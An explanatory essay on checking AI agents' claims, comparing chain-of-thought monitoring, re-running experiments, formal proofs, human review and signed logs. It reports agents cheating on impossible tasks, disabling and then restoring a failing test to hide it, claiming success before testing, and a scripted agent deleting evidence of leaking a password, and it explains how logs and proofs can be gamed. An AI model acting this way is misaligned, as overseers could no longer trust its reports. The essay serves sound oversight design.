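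The method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. According to Davies and Bearman, outsiders struggle to replicate the developers' findings, so a customer largely has to trust the developer. Customers also may not see the full reasoning, since *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI exposes only summaries. TheCoT alternative of monitoring a model's internal activity is, according to the same paper, still at the research stage.

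### Somebody repeats the work

If the company can repeat the agent's timings, it only has to trust its own measurements. Running the old and new engines again takes about half an hour.

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) calls its results preliminary because it accepted what the agent reported without running the code outside the agent's session.

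Repeating a calculation doesn't show that the agent interpreted the result correctly. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran five papers drafted by agents and reproduced the reported numbers every time, but found faults mainly in the conclusions. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another presented a gain from adding certain data to a model, although scrambled data had produced changes just as large. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying the claim in such a case, but it did not apply the rule in the draft. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that the code can also be wrong, because a program may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

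Running the whole experiment again is a harder test, because results can vary between runs. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) compared two methods of answering questions about videos. On 1,283 questions, one method scored 7.33 points higher than the other. In a repeat with the same settings and questions, it scored 4.05 points lower. Both differences were statistically significant because the significance test allowed for variation between questions but not between runs.

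*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) corrects a similar mistake in its earlier draft. The draft described four attempts to train an agent to make a particular click on a job site. The agent made the click in none of 14 tests, and the draft concluded that this kind of training couldn't teach it. In five new training runs with different random seeds, the agent's success rates on held-out examples were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

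Agents can do some of this replication themselves. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers. They reproduced 1,694 (77%), came close on 76 and failed on 420. A model extracted each result and a program checked it against fixed numerical tolerances, so an agent's own claim of success did not decide the verdict.

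Other results are less encouraging. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents fully recovered the reported number in only 15% to 27% of cases when they had to retrain a model. Agents did considerably worse when no code was available.

A failed replication is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the company is 90% sure that a published speedup is real. It uses an agent that recovers 27% of real results and never appears to confirm a false one. If the agent fails, the company should still be

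(0.9 × 0.73) / (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1) ≈ 87%

sure that the speedup is real. A success would be much more informative.

Researchers often don't publish enough for others to repeat an agent's run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. In laboratory science, replication is also slow and expensive. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that human scientists will only ever confirm a small fraction of the literature by experiment, and proposes using automated laboratories to check the most important and uncertain claims.

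### A formal proof

Some claims can be proved mathematically, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check the proof. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Ding and colleagues regard this kind of checking as the purest form of built-in verification, because the verdict doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

The database agent might rewrite queries into a faster form and prove that each rewritten query returns the same rows as the original. Unlike a test, this proof would cover every query of the kinds it describes, including future ones. Nobody would have to trust the agent or read the proof, which might be thousands of lines long.

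Somebody still has to read the statement that the agent has proved, because Lean can correctly accept a proof from which the company learns nothing. Suppose the agent proves that, on every query, the number of steps in the old plan minus the number in the new plan is at least zero. With integers, this would mean that no query takes more steps under the new plan. But if the statement uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 100 − 150 equals 0 and the statement is true of any plan, however slow.

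Other gaps are less obvious. If the statement treats query results as sets, which ignore repetition, an engine that drops duplicate rows would satisfy it. The agent might also prove something about a simplified model of the engine and then deliver code that behaves differently. A proof can establish a limit on the number of steps a program takes, but not a 30% speedup on a particular machine with next month's traffic.

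A formal statement therefore works best when an expert writes or approves it before the agent starts, for the same reason that the company should write the target for a forecast. Writing one for a whole database engine would be a large job, but it is easier for a small component or a purely mathematical problem. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid ones.

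### A person reviews the work

Human reviewers are most useful when no test or statement captures what the company wants. An engineer can judge whether colleagues can maintain the new engine, and whether a 19% gain justifies the extra complexity. Reviewers can also reject work that looks finished. In *MLReplicate* (2026), people reviewed the output of six systems that automate research and judged that none could reliably produce work ready for publication. The best system received a single strong-accept rating.

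People also make mistakes and disagree with each other. When two researchers independently sorted false claims into Yang and colleagues' eleven subtypes, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.757, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.655 for the subtype on which they agreed least. The human panels in the *Hearsay* experiments missed most of the altered records.

Careful review also takes time. An expert needed 13 minutes to resolve each of FutureSearch's forecasting questions, and reviewing a six-hour agent log could take much longer. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on the claims that determine what a company accepts, merges or deploys. For the database, these would include the claim that every query still returns the right rows.

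Random spot checks can supplement this, though they are better at finding a habit of misreporting than a single false report. If a fifth of an agent's reports contain a serious falsehood, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one report in a hundred does, the chance falls to about 10%.

Telling an agent that its work will be reviewed may also change its behaviour. Under Ghosh's ordinary instructions, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. With one added sentence saying that a person would review the work, it cheated on 6, and with one saying that an AI would read the transcript, it cheated on 8. It cheated on only 1 when the added sentence just told it not to special-case tests, so the prospect of being caught may not explain the effect. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, mentioning an auditor changed what some agents thought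 about more than what they did, so a company shouldn't rely on the warning alone.

### A signed log

Any check that relies on the log fails if someone has changed it. A signed log carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a standard format for logging agents' actions. The format requires software to record blocked and failed actions as well as successful ones, since a log of successes alone would be misleading.

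Msebenzi also notes that a signature, like a matching hash, can't show that an entry is true. The operator of the software can sign a false entry, or sign two different but internally consistent histories of the same session and show one to the company and the other to an auditor. Assay's *Tamper-evident evidence for AI agent runs*, the documentation of a commercial tool, also warns that a valid signature doesn't prove that the log includes every action.

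To show what signing adds, Ghosh scripted an agent to send out a secret password and then delete the evidence from its transcript. A simple program that searched the transcript for suspicious words found nothing, but a signed log that the agent couldn't access still contained the deleted calls. When Ghosh removed them from that log too, the log failed its signature check. This shows how tampering could work, but in 40 runs with a real model, Sonnet never altered its transcript. Ghosh also wrote the signing software, and outsiders have only Ghosh's word that the agents couldn't access the keys.

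Even without tampering, a complete log can reveal things that the finished work doesn't. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled a failing test, ran the tests and then restored the original file. The files it delivered showed no sign of this. If the database agent did the same, its log would contain a genuine "all tests pass" message, and the company would discover the disabled test only by looking at the edits just before and after that message.

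### Which methods to combine

| Method | What the agent did | What it achieved | What will hold in use | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading the log | Yes, if the log is complete | Only if the agent measured it properly | No | The log and the model |
| Confession | What the agent knows and admits | What the agent knows and admits | Doubts only | The agent's honesty |
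| Chain of thought | May show that the agent knew a claim was false | May show that the agent knew a claim was false | Doubts only | The developer, and that the text reflects the reasoning |
| Re-running the measurement | No | Yes, on the same cases | Only with new cases | Whoever runs it |
| Formal proof | No | Yes, for the proved property | Yes, for the proved property | The proof checker, the statement and its match to the code |
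| Human review | Spot checks | Qualities that tests don't measure | An informed opinion | The reviewer |
| Signed log | Shows only that entries haven't changed | No | No | The recording software and the key holder |
| Commitment with a hidden test | No | Yes, on the hidden cases | An estimate | The test and whoever runs it |

For the database job, a hidden test works well with a log outside the agent's reach. The test measures the speedup without relying on the agent's account, and the log can show whether the agent disabled tests or left its last edit untested. A model can read the log and pass doubtful claims to an engineer, along with anything the agent mentions in its final report. The engineer then has time to examine the code and the few claims the decision depends on. If another company runs the agent, an outside party should also sign the log.

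Adding a second check of the same kind may not help much. FaithDetector missed 13% of the false or unsupported claims. If another checker also missed 13%, and its mistakes were unrelated to FaithDetector's, the two together would miss less than 2%. But if both were built on the same model and read the same incomplete log, they might make the same mistakes and still miss 13%.

Checks that use different evidence are more likely to catch what the others miss. In Ghosh's 40 runs, the model judge caught the only cheat, which the program reading the signed log missed. The judge missed an attempt to use the network, which the operating system's own counter recorded. The log also showed that five agents reported success before running any tests. All five corrected their reports before finishing, so the final versions don't show the early claims.

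Scientific claims need a different combination of checks. Others should be able to run the code, and an important result should hold up in reruns with different random seeds. A program can apply the rule the agent registered for interpreting the result, which would have caught the unqualified abstract in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. An expert still has to decide whether the experiment answers the question.

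Research systems rarely include independent checks of this kind. Ding and colleagues found nine that could run experiments, assess the results and choose what to do next without a person. For seven of them, the only check was to mechanically rerun something. The eighth system's developers claimed to have validated its results but had no external check. The ninth, the only one with external validation, predates language-model agents and takes physical measurements of materials.
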